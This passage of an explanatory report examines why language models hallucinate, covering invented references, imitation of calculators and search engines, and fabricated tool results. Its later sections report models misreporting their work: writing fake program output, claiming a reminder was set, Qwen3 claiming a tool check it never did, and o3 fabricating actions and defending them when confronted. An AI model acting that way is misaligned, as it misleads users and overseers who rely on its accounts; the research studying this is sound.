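where $\text{err}$ is the share of birthday questions that the model answers wrongly, $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $E$ is the number of wrong dates for each person (364) and $N$ is the number of training statements. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$, it gives the following:

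| Training statements | Subtracted for the number of wrong dates | Subtracted for sample size | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 90.3 points | None (the result is below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as an error rate of at least 20% when the singleton rate is 20%. This is a good approximation only for very large amounts of data. They also prove that the bound is nearly tight. With 100 million statements, a suitable training procedure can keep the error rate below about 20.1%.

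The last term, $\delta$, measures *miscalibration*, the mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns to statements and how often such statements occur in the kind of text it learned from. The first stage of training drives $\delta$ towards zero, because correcting any mismatch improves the model's predictions. A model that answered "I don't know" about every missing person would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large, since real texts do give those people's birthdays. The bound therefore applies to the *base model* produced by the first stage, but need not apply after later training. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies that it does not know.

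The proof also assumes that training texts contain no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mention them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. However, errors should be less frequent where the assumption that facts are arbitrary fails. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arbitrary facts with *systematic* ones, which follow from rules. Some parts of a reference are systematic. For example, Haiku could work out the year of a volume of *Polymer* from the volume number.

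*Innovation* (2026) points out a further limit in the original version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training texts contains it, whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any true sentence missing from Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors and adds questions and "I don't know" answers. Even so, the bound explains why rare facts cause errors better than it predicts the error rate of a particular product.

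### Rewards for guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to make them answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models work against this. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. If a model's guess at a date has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" usually earns none. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.5$ the deduction is one point, so the same guess would earn $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

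This calculation shows that guessing raises scores on such tests, but not that the tests cause models to guess. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for evidence of a link. The main experiment used twelve versions of openly available models from 2024, covering base models and three later training stages. Each answered 900 questions from memory. A third were about well-known works, a third were about obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation.

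On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions, partly because base models rarely cite anything. The base version of OLMo-2 gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. Most of the rise came in the first stage after base training, when models learn to imitate sample answers, before any training on which answers people prefer. Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where the incentive to invent is strongest, but it was not. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly, but not proven", since simply following instructions could produce the same results.

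The wording of the request had a clearer effect. When Naboulsi asked the further-trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34% to 74%, or from 32% to 57% under more conservative scoring. The share was 45% when the request was for a longer answer and didn't mention citations. Across all twelve models, adding that it is better to admit uncertainty than to guess cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because so many of the questions were obscure or unanswerable.

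Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer has to produce some continuation and has no internal representation of what it knows, so no scoring rule could teach it when to decline. In their view, only an outside program that checks each claim can prevent hallucinations. The point about continuations is weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. The claim that the model has no internal representation of what it knows conflicts with the findings of Ferrando and colleagues, and with another of Naboulsi's experiments. In that experiment, a simple classifier that read the internal numbers of one small model, Tülu-3-8B, scored an invented citation as more suspect than a real one 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations, so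 the signal seems to be specific to this kind of text. It is also unclear how much a model uses this signal when it writes. Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they argue that an outside check supplies a record to compare the answer with, which the model lacks.

In an essay on ScienceAlert, Wei Xing doubts that developers will adopt the remedy, because users want confident answers to every question and because a model needs more computation to estimate whether its confidence is high enough to answer.

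### Why references are a hard case

A reference in a scientific article has a highly predictable form: authors, year, title, journal, volume, pages and often a DOI, a code that identifies one publication. Models reproduce this form easily because it is so common in training texts. But an article's page range appears only in references to that article and can't be worked out from the rest of the reference. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* describes the same problem with bacterial names, where strict naming rules make even an invented species look real at a glance.

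*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with wrong details. The invented references often contain real parts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that many of those in a study by Walters and Wilder (2023) combined the names of real authors with made-up titles. A web link doesn't show that a reference is real, either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that earlier research found links in 18% of invented references and 5% of real ones.

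*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of which parts of a reference go wrong. In June 2025, a team at Deakin University in Australia had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders and checked all 176 references by hand. GPT-4o had invented 35 of them and supplied DOIs for 33 of those. Of these DOIs, 21 were genuine but led to unrelated articles, so a reader who checked only whether the link worked would have accepted the references.

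The other 141 references were to real publications. Of these, 77 were correct in every detail and 64 contained errors. The paper's discussion section swaps these two numbers, and its abstract gives the share of invented or faulty references as nearly two-thirds. The counts in the results give 99 of 176, or 56%.

Among the references to real publications, 15% had the wrong author list, 23% the wrong year, 30% the wrong volume and 38% the wrong DOI. These errors clustered in the same references, since 55% of the references were entirely correct, compared with about 10% if errors in the eight details the team checked were independent. GPT-4o seems to have recalled some references almost whole and others only in part, filling the gaps with plausible details.

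A model has no stored authors for a paper it invents, just as no object had been fixed in the game of 20 questions. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested references by asking a model several times, in separate conversations, who had written a paper it had cited. They treated inconsistent answers as a warning sign. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that checks of this kind reduced the rate of false references by 20–30%.

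### How many references are invented?

As far as we can tell from the studies, the rates below are for references that models wrote from memory. We treat search products separately because their citations also fail in other ways.

| Model | Date | Field | References checked | Invented or not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 42 topics in many fields | 636, together with GPT-4 | 55% |
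| GPT-4 | 2023 | The same 42 topics | See above | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | Natural sciences; humanities | Ten literature reviews | 27%; 23% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 10,000 papers across disciplines | 274,000 | 50–60% |
| GPT-4o | June 2025 | Mental health | 176 | 20% |

The 2023 figures come from Walters and Wilder, whose test predates routine web search in ChatGPT. The 2024 figures come from Mugaanyi and colleagues, as reported by Linardon and colleagues. The largest test, by Algaba and colleagues, explicitly studied a model without retrieval. Linardon and colleagues supplied no retrieved material in their own prompts, but they do not state whether ChatGPT's search feature was off. If it was on, their 20% figure may understate how often GPT-4o invents references from memory.

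Even so, the two results for GPT-4o differ by more than a factor of two, probably in part because the tasks differed. A model that writes a literature review can choose which works to cite and may favour those it recalls well. Algaba and colleagues asked for references to suit 10,000 particular papers, which left the model less choice. The Deakin study also used only one review for each of its six prompts, so another run could have given a noticeably different rate.

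Rates also vary widely between developers. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the share of invalid citations ranged from 14% (DeepSeek) to 95% (Hunyuan). It treated online search as a separate factor, so these figures probably describe models working from memory. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models but still does so sometimes. This comparison covers all kinds of hallucination and gives no separate rate for references.

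Models invent far fewer references on well-known subjects, which fits the argument about rare facts. In the Deakin study, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, a heavily studied subject, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. For a specialised review of digital treatments for binge eating, it invented 46%. About 90% of the real references in the Algaba study were to papers among the most cited 10% in their field. A model working from memory is therefore most reliable for well-known papers, which researchers are most likely to know already.

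## When is an imitation as good as the tool?

Suppose a model correctly gives the authors, title, journal, year and DOI of a real medical article from memory. Yesterday, the journal retracted the article because its findings were unreliable, and posted a notice on the article's page. Anyone who looks the article up on the journal's website now sees the notice, but the model gives the same answer as last week because the retraction has not changed its weights.

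If the same user asks for 36 + 59, the model answers 95, and no event can make that answer out of date. The correct result of a calculation depends only on the input $x$, while the correct result of a lookup depends on the query $q$ and on the record $D$ as it stands at time $t$:

$$\text{calculation: } f(x) \qquad\qquad \text{lookup: } f(q, D_t)$$

A calculation only has to be correct, and a model's output will be correct if its weights contain a good enough way to compute $f(x)$. A retrieved answer also has to depend on the record, so that it would change if the record changed.

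Real tools meet this requirement to different degrees. A general search engine reflects the retraction only after it revisits the page. An offline copy of a database never reflects it, but the copy has a date, and its owner can replace it with a newer one. A model's memory also depends on records in a limited way, since the model would probably have learned a different title if the article had carried one before training. But that memory is old and undated, and an unknown amount is missing from it.

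Average accuracy can hide this weakness. If journals have retracted one in every 1,000 articles, a model that treats every article as sound is right about 999 of every 1,000 and wrong about the only one that matters to a user checking for retractions. If a share $c$ of records changes each year, a model that memorised all of them perfectly is right about a share $(1-c)^k$ after $k$ years. With $c = 2\%$, that is 97% after eighteen months, and every error is in a record that has changed.

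Many everyday questions combine a calculation with a lookup. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a search engine converting 36,500 US dollars to pounds. The engine has to look up the exchange rate and then multiply. At 0.75 pounds to the dollar the answer is £27,375, and at 0.80 it is £29,200. A model that multiplies perfectly but uses last year's rate gives the wrong amount.

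How reliable an imitation calculator needs to be depends on what a mistake costs. If the model is right with probability $p$, a wrong answer costs $L$ and running a real calculator costs $c$, the imitation is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p) \times L < c$$

The best model in the four-digit multiplication test described earlier had $p = 0.993$. If a mistake costs £10, the expected loss is 7 pence per multiplication. That may be acceptable for a rough estimate, but a payroll office doing 1,000 multiplications would expect seven errors. Since a real calculator costs almost nothing to run, there is rarely a good reason to use even a very accurate imitation instead.

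### Simulated storms and simulated sums

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind that seems to rule out imitation calculators. Searle imagines being locked in a room with Chinese symbols, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some symbols to others. By following the rules, he writes answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He writes that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and that we should not expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

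By the same reasoning, a model that simulates a calculator would not really calculate, but its answer can still be as useful as a calculator's. A simulated storm cannot water a field because it produces only text. People use a calculator to get a number, and if the calculator and the simulation both give 95, either answer works equally well on a tax return.

Searle grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about rain. In his view, a computer that prints 4 in reply to "2 plus 2" does not know that the symbol means 4. This applies equally to the adding machine and the language model, so it gives no reason to prefer either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Fred Dretske argued in 1985 that adding machines don't literally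 add, and that people do the adding with the machines' help. That view also applies to both the calculator and the model.

The opposite view appears in Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, a collection of papers from a 1991 meeting. Larry Hauser argues that his pocket calculator, Cal, really calculates. One objection is that Cal can do nothing else, and that one ability alone is too little to count as mental. In reply, Hauser imagines programming a laptop to emulate Cal, so that it computes the same functions by the same procedures. He writes that it would be odd to say that the laptop calculates and Cal does not, just because the laptop can also do other things. For Hauser, the procedure doesn't have to be the one people normally use, as long as a person could follow it by hand and would be calculating in doing so.

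Hauser also concludes that Cal thinks, since calculating is a kind of thinking. William Rapaport replies that this is true only in a weak and unexciting sense of "thinking". Whether Cal thinks doesn't matter to the dispute about imitation tools, which depends only on the claim that Cal calculates.

Hauser's test gives mixed results for language models. Some models in effect add 36 and 59 by turning the hands of several clocks, and a person who did this would count as calculating. A person who recites "seven eights are fifty-six" is remembering a result that somebody else worked out. Claude 3.5 Haiku was neither calculating nor remembering when it adjusted its working to reach the figure a user had suggested. Whether a model calculates therefore depends on its internal process, which its output does not reveal. This matters to users because a method of calculation, unlike a memorised list,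 also works for numbers that never appeared in the training text.

A lookup is as easy to imitate as a sum, because its output is text, but it is harder to emulate, because the procedure alone cannot produce the right text. To emulate a library's catalogue perfectly, a laptop would need all the catalogue's current entries, which would make it a second copy of the catalogue. Without the entries, it could reproduce only the format.

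### Knowledge from instruments

A driver can learn from a fuel gauge that the tank is nearly empty without knowing how the gauge works. In 2006, the philosopher Ernest Sosa compared this kind of knowledge with knowledge from *testimony*, meaning what other people tell us, and argued that both depend on the source being reliable. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief needs a reliable source to be justified, but Turri writes that nearly all who address the question accept that knowledge requires reliability.

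By this standard, someone who gets the product of two numbers from a sufficiently reliable model can know the answer, whether or not the model "really" multiplies. But a source is reliable only for certain questions under certain conditions. A model may be reliable for four-digit multiplication and famous papers but unreliable for obscure papers. Unlike a thermometer, which has its range printed on the scale, an ordinary chat window doesn't show these limits.

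One objection to Sosa's comparison is that some attitudes make sense towards people but not towards instruments, as when we resent a friend for lying about the time but not a clock for being slow. If testimony is valuable partly because somebody takes responsibility for it, reliability doesn't fully explain its value. On this view, a model's answers are worth less as testimony than those of a human expert with the same error rate, even though both answer in sentences.

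Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge comes closest to the distinction between calculation and retrieval. Roughly, a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. If a journal retracted an article, a user who checked the journal's website would see the notice and stop believing that the article had not been retracted, but a user who relied on the model would continue to believe it. By Nozick's standard, the model's user therefore lacks knowledge even before any retraction, while the belief is still true.

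The same condition doesn't constrain anything in the case of 36 + 59 = 95, because that sum is true in every possible situation, so we can assess only the quality of the method.

Nozick's condition is controversial, and Sosa has defended a different one, that the belief could not easily have been false. Retractions are rare, so a belief that a paper has not been retracted, based on a model's memory, might pass Sosa's test while failing Nozick's. A belief about a share price based on the model's memory fails both tests because share prices change constantly. So a model's memory is a better substitute for a lookup when the record hardly ever changes, as with the publication year of an old book, although the user still gets no link to the record.

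### Could a model replace the search index?

A search engine traditionally relies on an *index*, which, like the index of a book, lists the documents that contain each word. The engine uses it to find documents for a query and then ranks them. Metzler and three colleagues at Google proposed replacing all of this with a single model. Training the model on the documents would replace building the index, and generating an answer would replace finding and ranking documents. They presented the idea as a research proposal and said it was not a plan for any Google product.

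Metzler and colleagues argued that people with a question would like to ask an expert, but a search engine gives them a list of references to read. Language models answer directly, but their paper called these models "dilettantes" because they cannot justify an answer by pointing to the documents they learned it from. The models learn which words go together, but not which document contained them.

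The proposed remedy was a *corpus model*, which would also learn an identifier for every document. It could output the identifiers of documents relevant to a question, or use a document's identifier to produce a summary of it or a list of related documents. If asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, it would write a balanced answer with a reference for each claim.

Metzler and colleagues acknowledged several difficulties. Every new document needs a new identifier, so the model might have to grow with the web. Training on new documents can damage what a model learned from old ones, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. They considered it even harder to make a model forget everything about a deleted document, whereas software can delete a document's entry from an index. Their proposal left open how the model's answers would keep up with changes to documents, which is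 the problem in the case of the retracted article.

The same problem already arises with personal data. Sadeddine and colleagues note that European data protection law gives people the right to correct or withdraw information about themselves, but that a model may keep repeating it after they remove it from the web. They cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers told a GPT model to repeat the word "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions, it wrote a person's name, telephone numbers and fax number. Researchers are trying to find and edit the parts of a model that hold such data.

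*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) rejected the proposal by Metzler and colleagues on technical and conceptual grounds. Metzler and colleagues had listed arithmetic among the abilities that future models would need. Shah and Bender called this a "category error" because language models are built to predict words. They said that models get sums right only when they happen to put together suitable strings from their training data.

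Later evidence, including the studies of models' internals described earlier, contradicts this explanation. There are about 40 million different pairs of four-digit numbers, far more than are likely to appear with their products in training text, yet the best models multiply random pairs almost without error. Shah and Bender were right that nobody designed these models to do arithmetic, but models can acquire such abilities through training.

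Their technical objection about sources has held up better. They imagine a user who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" A model might write an answer that draws on several websites and then generate a link to one of them. They write that nothing in the proposed design ensures a reliable connection between the text and the cited page. Better word prediction does not resolve this objection, because the objection is about whether the text depends on the page it cites.

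Shah and Bender gave more weight to their conceptual objection, that even accurate answers can be a poor substitute for a list of results. The websites that match the eviction question belong to governments, charities and predatory companies, and a list lets the user see who is offering help and compare them. Shah and Bender use an older framework that sorts searches into $2^4 = 16$ kinds by four two-way choices, such as whether the user is looking for a known item or scanning a range, and whether the aim is to select something or to learn. They accept that a chat system can help users find a known item, but argue that it serves many of the other kinds of search badly.

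In another of their examples, a person in the United States asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, not knowing that each service accepts only patients of certain insurance plans or hospitals. A list of results would show which organisation runs each service, while a model might give one number and leave out the restriction. The University of Washington (2022) describes a real case in which a friend of Bender's waited on hold for a long time, then reached a nurse who could not help because the friend had the wrong medical plan.

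These examples don't all favour search engines. Shah and Bender report that in 2021 Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Google had displayed an extract from a web page, so the answer depended on a record, but it was still a bad answer to a question with a false premise. The user with the nurse problem also has to notice the organisations' names and realise that they matter, whereas a human specialist would ask about insurance. Shah and Bender thought a chat system would need "science-fiction level advances" to replace such a specialist, but current systems can ask such follow-up questions.

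They also doubted that users wanted a search system that acts like an expert, and called it "a technologist's dream". The spread of chat systems has weakened that argument, but commercial products have generally kept the index. Sadeddine and colleagues describe Google placing AI-written overviews above its search results and Microsoft's Bing offering to send queries to its chat system, Copilot. Combining retrieval with a model gives users the direct reply that Metzler and colleagues wanted, without requiring the model to memorise the web.

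Researchers have also continued to work on models that generate search results themselves. The *ZeroSearch* paper describes one of these, RetroLLM, as generating evidence directly from a collection of documents through *constrained decoding*. In this technique, software limits the model at each step to tokens that meet a rule, which here is that the text so far must match a passage in the collection. The model can't invent a passage, though it can choose an irrelevant one. If a curator deletes a document and updates the collection, the model can no longer quote it. The output depends on the record again, but only because the system keeps a record outside the model's weights.

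### Using an imitation on purpose

Some researchers choose an imitation knowing exactly what it is. The team behind *ZeroSearch*, mostly at Alibaba, wanted to teach small models to use a search engine through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This can take hundreds of thousands of searches. A commercial search engine charges for them, and the quality of its results varies in ways the researchers cannot control. They therefore had a second model play the search engine:

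1. A model answered questions with the help of a real search engine, and the researchers collected its queries and the documents that came back.
2. A model labelled each document "useful" if it contained enough information to answer the query, and "noisy" otherwise.
3. The researchers trained the simulator on these examples. Its prompt begins "You are the Google search engine" and asks for five useful or five noisy documents of about 30 words each.
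4. The learner practised on the simulator and earned a higher score the more closely the words of its final answer matched the correct answer.

The simulator produced more noisy documents as training went on. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noise was

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{4^{\,i/m} - 1}{3}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

where $p_s$ is the probability at the start and $p_e$ the probability at the end. Halfway through, the fraction equals $(2-1)/3$, so the noise has risen by only a third of its total increase. The learner can first pick up the basic procedure from good results, and then has to cope with bad ones.

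After training, every learner used the real Google for the test. The scores below are for Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with about 3 billion weights. Each score is the average percentage of exactly correct answers across seven question sets.

| Search engine used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 8.8 |
| Simulator with 14 billion weights, prompt only | 31.5 |
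| Trained simulator, 3 billion weights | 30.5 |
| Trained simulator, 7 billion weights | 33.5 |
| Trained simulator, 14 billion weights | 34.5 |
| Google | 32.8 |

The largest simulator did slightly better than Google, and the schedule of rising noise seems to explain much of its lead. When the researchers kept the probability of noise at 50% throughout, the score fell to 32.6, just below Google's. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 36.1 with the schedule, 34.8 with constant noise and 34.2 with Google. The imitation had a practical advantage because the researchers could set the quality of its results but not Google's.

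Invented documents do little harm in this setting because the learner is acquiring skills, such as when to search, how to phrase a query and what to do with poor results. The researchers also excluded the documents' text from the training updates, so the learner was not trained to reproduce it. After training, the learner needs facts, so the researchers connect it to a real search engine.

The scores therefore don't show that a model could replace Google for ordinary users. To make up for gaps in the simulator's knowledge, the team put the learner's question and its correct answer in the simulator's prompt, but a person searching for an answer would not have it to provide. The questions also came from fixed sets with stored answers, so the experiment did not test whether the simulator could keep up with changing information. Imitating the search engine also required extra hardware, since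 the team ran the simulator on four graphics processors and trained the learner on four more.

A similar argument supports using models to simulate tools when testing AI agents, as *OccuBench* does. A believable booking system is enough to test whether an agent would cancel the wrong customer's flight, and a mistake does no harm because no real customers are involved. The test is informative only if a real booking system could have returned the same results. If the simulator reports a flight as full and then sells the agent a seat on it, the error is in the simulator, and the agent may have acted correctly given what it saw.

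## Do models say so when no tool has run?

The researchers who trained small models on a simulated search engine knew that its documents were invented, but an ordinary user usually learns that a result was invented only if the chat system discloses it. A reply contains a *fabricated tool result* when it attributes a value or action to a tool that did not return or perform it. Measured rates range from zero to about three quarters of replies, depending on the model and the task.

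### Requests to a system without tools

O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied the chat service behind WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Anonymous users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in return for sharing their transcripts. The service certainly had no tools, because its public source code shows that only text passed to and from the model. Whatever the model wrote, it could not open a web page, run a program or recall an earlier chat.

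The researchers searched the 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code for requests that assumed the system had an ability it lacked. Language models picked out possible cases, and at least one person read each of them. After the team removed duplicates and chats partly in other languages, 450 conversations with such requests remained. The team then checked the system's replies for explicit corrections, meaning first-person statements such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access".

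| What the request presupposed | Conversations | With an explicit correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online resource | 221 | 25.3% |
| Working out a calculation | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running a program | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing a picture, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% |

Corrections were most common for pictures, probably because a text-only system can't fake a picture as easily as it can write a summary of a page it has not opened.

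These percentages are rough. The search missed gentler hints, such as a note that a program might need adapting to the real web page, but it also counted refusals anywhere in the conversation, even about something else. In the last three groups, the researchers left out users who seemed content to receive a program instead of a result, which probably raised the share of refusals. Some replies without a correction were not false, because they gave the right answer to an easy sum and didn't mention how the model had reached it.

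Others were plainly fabricated. One user gave eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The model wrote a Python script to try the combinations, followed by a block labelled "Output" with two answers: 30, 105, 248 and 6, and 248, 101, 26 and 14. Both sets add up to 389, but neither 6 nor 14 was among the user's numbers, so a working script could not have printed them. Each comes last in its set, so the model may have picked three numbers from the list and then added whatever brought the total to 389.

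Another user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The model had not seen the file, but its program referred to columns named Month, Day and Hour. When the program failed, the model told the user to check that these columns existed, but did not mention that it had guessed their names. A third user asked for a reminder to call somebody in two days, and the model replied that it had set one.

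The logs cannot show what these users believed. Someone who asks a chat system to run a program may think it can, may be testing it, or may have pasted in a homework question without much thought. O'Brien and colleagues flagged about a fifth of the requests to run a program as possible coursework. A user who stops writing after a fabricated answer may have trusted it or given up.

Repeated requests are slightly more informative. O'Brien and colleagues treated each internet address as one user and found that 26 of the 144 users who expected web access did so in more than one conversation, compared with none of the 62 who asked for a picture or other non-text output. Users who saw the system fail may have learned that it couldn't produce such output, while those who received an invented summary may have kept believing that it had web access. But the researchers point out that users who saw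 the system fail may have stopped using it, which would produce the same pattern.

### Newer models without tools

Later models do better at admitting that a tool is missing, though not consistently. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the summary of Anthropic's tests mentioned earlier, reports how often models avoided inventing anything when a prompt called for an ability they didn't have. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 84.8% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 35.1%, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 in 26.0%. The prompts were designed to expose invention, so these figures don't measure how often it happens in everyday use.

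In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for 296 different tools, such as a question about the current time in a named village. No request could be answered without its tool. With no tools attached, Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, made up a tool or a tool's output in 5.1% of cases. With an irrelevant tool attached, such as a calculator for a weather question, the error rate was 46.6%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second also counts attempts to use the irrelevant tool. Still, the model was much worse at recognising that it had the wrong tool than at recognising that it had no tool.

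The forum post *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* describes asking the same model for Apple's share price without giving it any tools. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it needed a tool named get_stock_price and would check whether it was available. It then wrote that the tool was available, and answered that the price was $193.67. The model had no such tool and had not checked for one. It only wrote the sentence that would normally follow a check.

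The post describes the Llama models it compared as having passed, but one of them, Llama 4 Scout, falsely claimed tool use 16.7% of the time, the same rate as Qwen3. With 6 to 14 trials per condition, that could be as few as one or two replies, so the post is useful as an illustration but not as a ranking.

### Models that skip their tools

A model with working tools can still answer without them. Gurram found fabricated results in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on which of 13 agents was tested. An automatic rule counted a result as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the final answer claimed a result or a completed action.

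The runs came from an experiment in which Gurram replaced one value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong one, for example Manchester instead of London. The replacement is unlikely to have caused the fabrications, since it happened only in calls that the harness was about to execute. The main cause was the harness rule described earlier, which accepted a final answer before the accompanying tool call had run. This happened in 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs in which no tool ran.

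The overall rate depends on two things:

$$\text{fabrication rate} = P(\text{no tool runs}) \times P(\text{model asserts a result} \mid \text{no tool runs})$$

The next table separates them. Its figures come from a language model that Gurram used as a judge. They are higher than the rule's because the rule missed about a third of the cases that the judge flagged. Gurram has not yet checked either the judge or the rule against human verdicts.

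| Model | Runs in which no tool ran | Of these, with a fabricated result | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 190 of 200 | 131 (69%) | 65.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 200 | 97 (77%) | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 of 200 | 29 (24%) | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 of 200 | 28 (93%) | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | – | 0.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini invented results at almost the same overall rate. GPT-4o-mini often finished without running a tool, but usually didn't assert a result when this happened. GPT-4.1-mini nearly always ran a tool, but invented a result almost every time it didn't. A better harness would make tools run more often, but wouldn't change what a model writes when none has run.

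The rate depends on both the model and the harness. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs in Gurram's harness, but in 93.5% when it used its native function-calling interface. GPT-4o ran a tool every time under the same rule that Gemini-2.0-Flash almost always broke. The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause of the fabrications. In a smaller test with four OpenAI models, Gurram found fabrications in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

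*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separately measures how often models skip a tool they need and how often they misuse its result. It has 750 tasks that need a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In each, the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would probably remember, so an answer from memory is easy to recognise. The 19 models in the main ranking skipped the tool in 12% to 29% of these tasks. They called it but added invented data in at most 2.4%. All but two ignored the tool's result in less than 6% of tasks, while two Llama 3.1 models ignored it in 11% and 30%.

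Models ignored tool results most often in finance. Soni reports a median of 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, leaving out the Llama models and using only an automatic rule. A model probably has some share price in memory that it could give instead of the one the tool returns.

A model can skip a tool without being dishonest, and Soni's label for skipping does not record whether the model said it was answering from memory. Soni also left two models out of the ranking because they wrote tool-style answers without a properly executed call, so the ranking omits some of the clearest cases of a model playing a tool's role.

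### Tools that return nothing usable

The tools in Soni's test returned complete, readable values, but Sethi and colleagues tested what models do when a tool fails, using questions about 16 fictional company systems, such as bank accounts and flight records. Gemini 2.5 Flash was honest about explicit errors but not about blacked-out values, and the study covered eight kinds of failure in all. Each row below covers 86 questions, asked with a prompt like those in deployed products. As before, false replies include untrue reasons for withholding a value.

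| What the tool returned | Status it reported | False replies |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| A response without the field needed | OK | 14.0% |
| Nothing | OK | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

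Despite the zeros, the model may not always be honest about errors. With 172 questions, the true rate could still be one or two per cent, and under a neutral prompt the rate was 1.2% for each kind of error. But the difference from the other rows is far too large to be chance. The two highest rates are for responses that had something else in place of the value.

The label also covers two different replies. If a tool returns "#Zx!!" as an account balance, the model may invent a balance of $4,182.30 or report that the balance is #Zx!!. Sethi and colleagues count both as fabrications, so we can't tell from the 45.3% how often the model made up a believable value. That is the more dangerous error because the user has no reason to doubt the value. The models gave a value with a warning only once in 5,111 replies.

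Part of the problem is that standard prompts often don't tell the model what to do when a tool fails. Sethi and colleagues found no such instruction in the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents. With the prompt from one of them, CrewAI, 24.7% of replies were false.

The researchers then added an instruction to their prompt, telling the model to begin its reply with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. This lowered false replies from 14.1% to 0.9% across all the failures. An instruction to check the tool's response, without the status line, lowered them only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. But the status line is weaker evidence than a tool record because the model writes it.

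### Claims about work that agents did not do

In April 2025, the research group Transluce described a similar problem in a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In a sentence that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Transluce reported that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests". When users confronted it, o3 elaborately justified the fabrications. OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, but agents built on newer models still report work they have not done.

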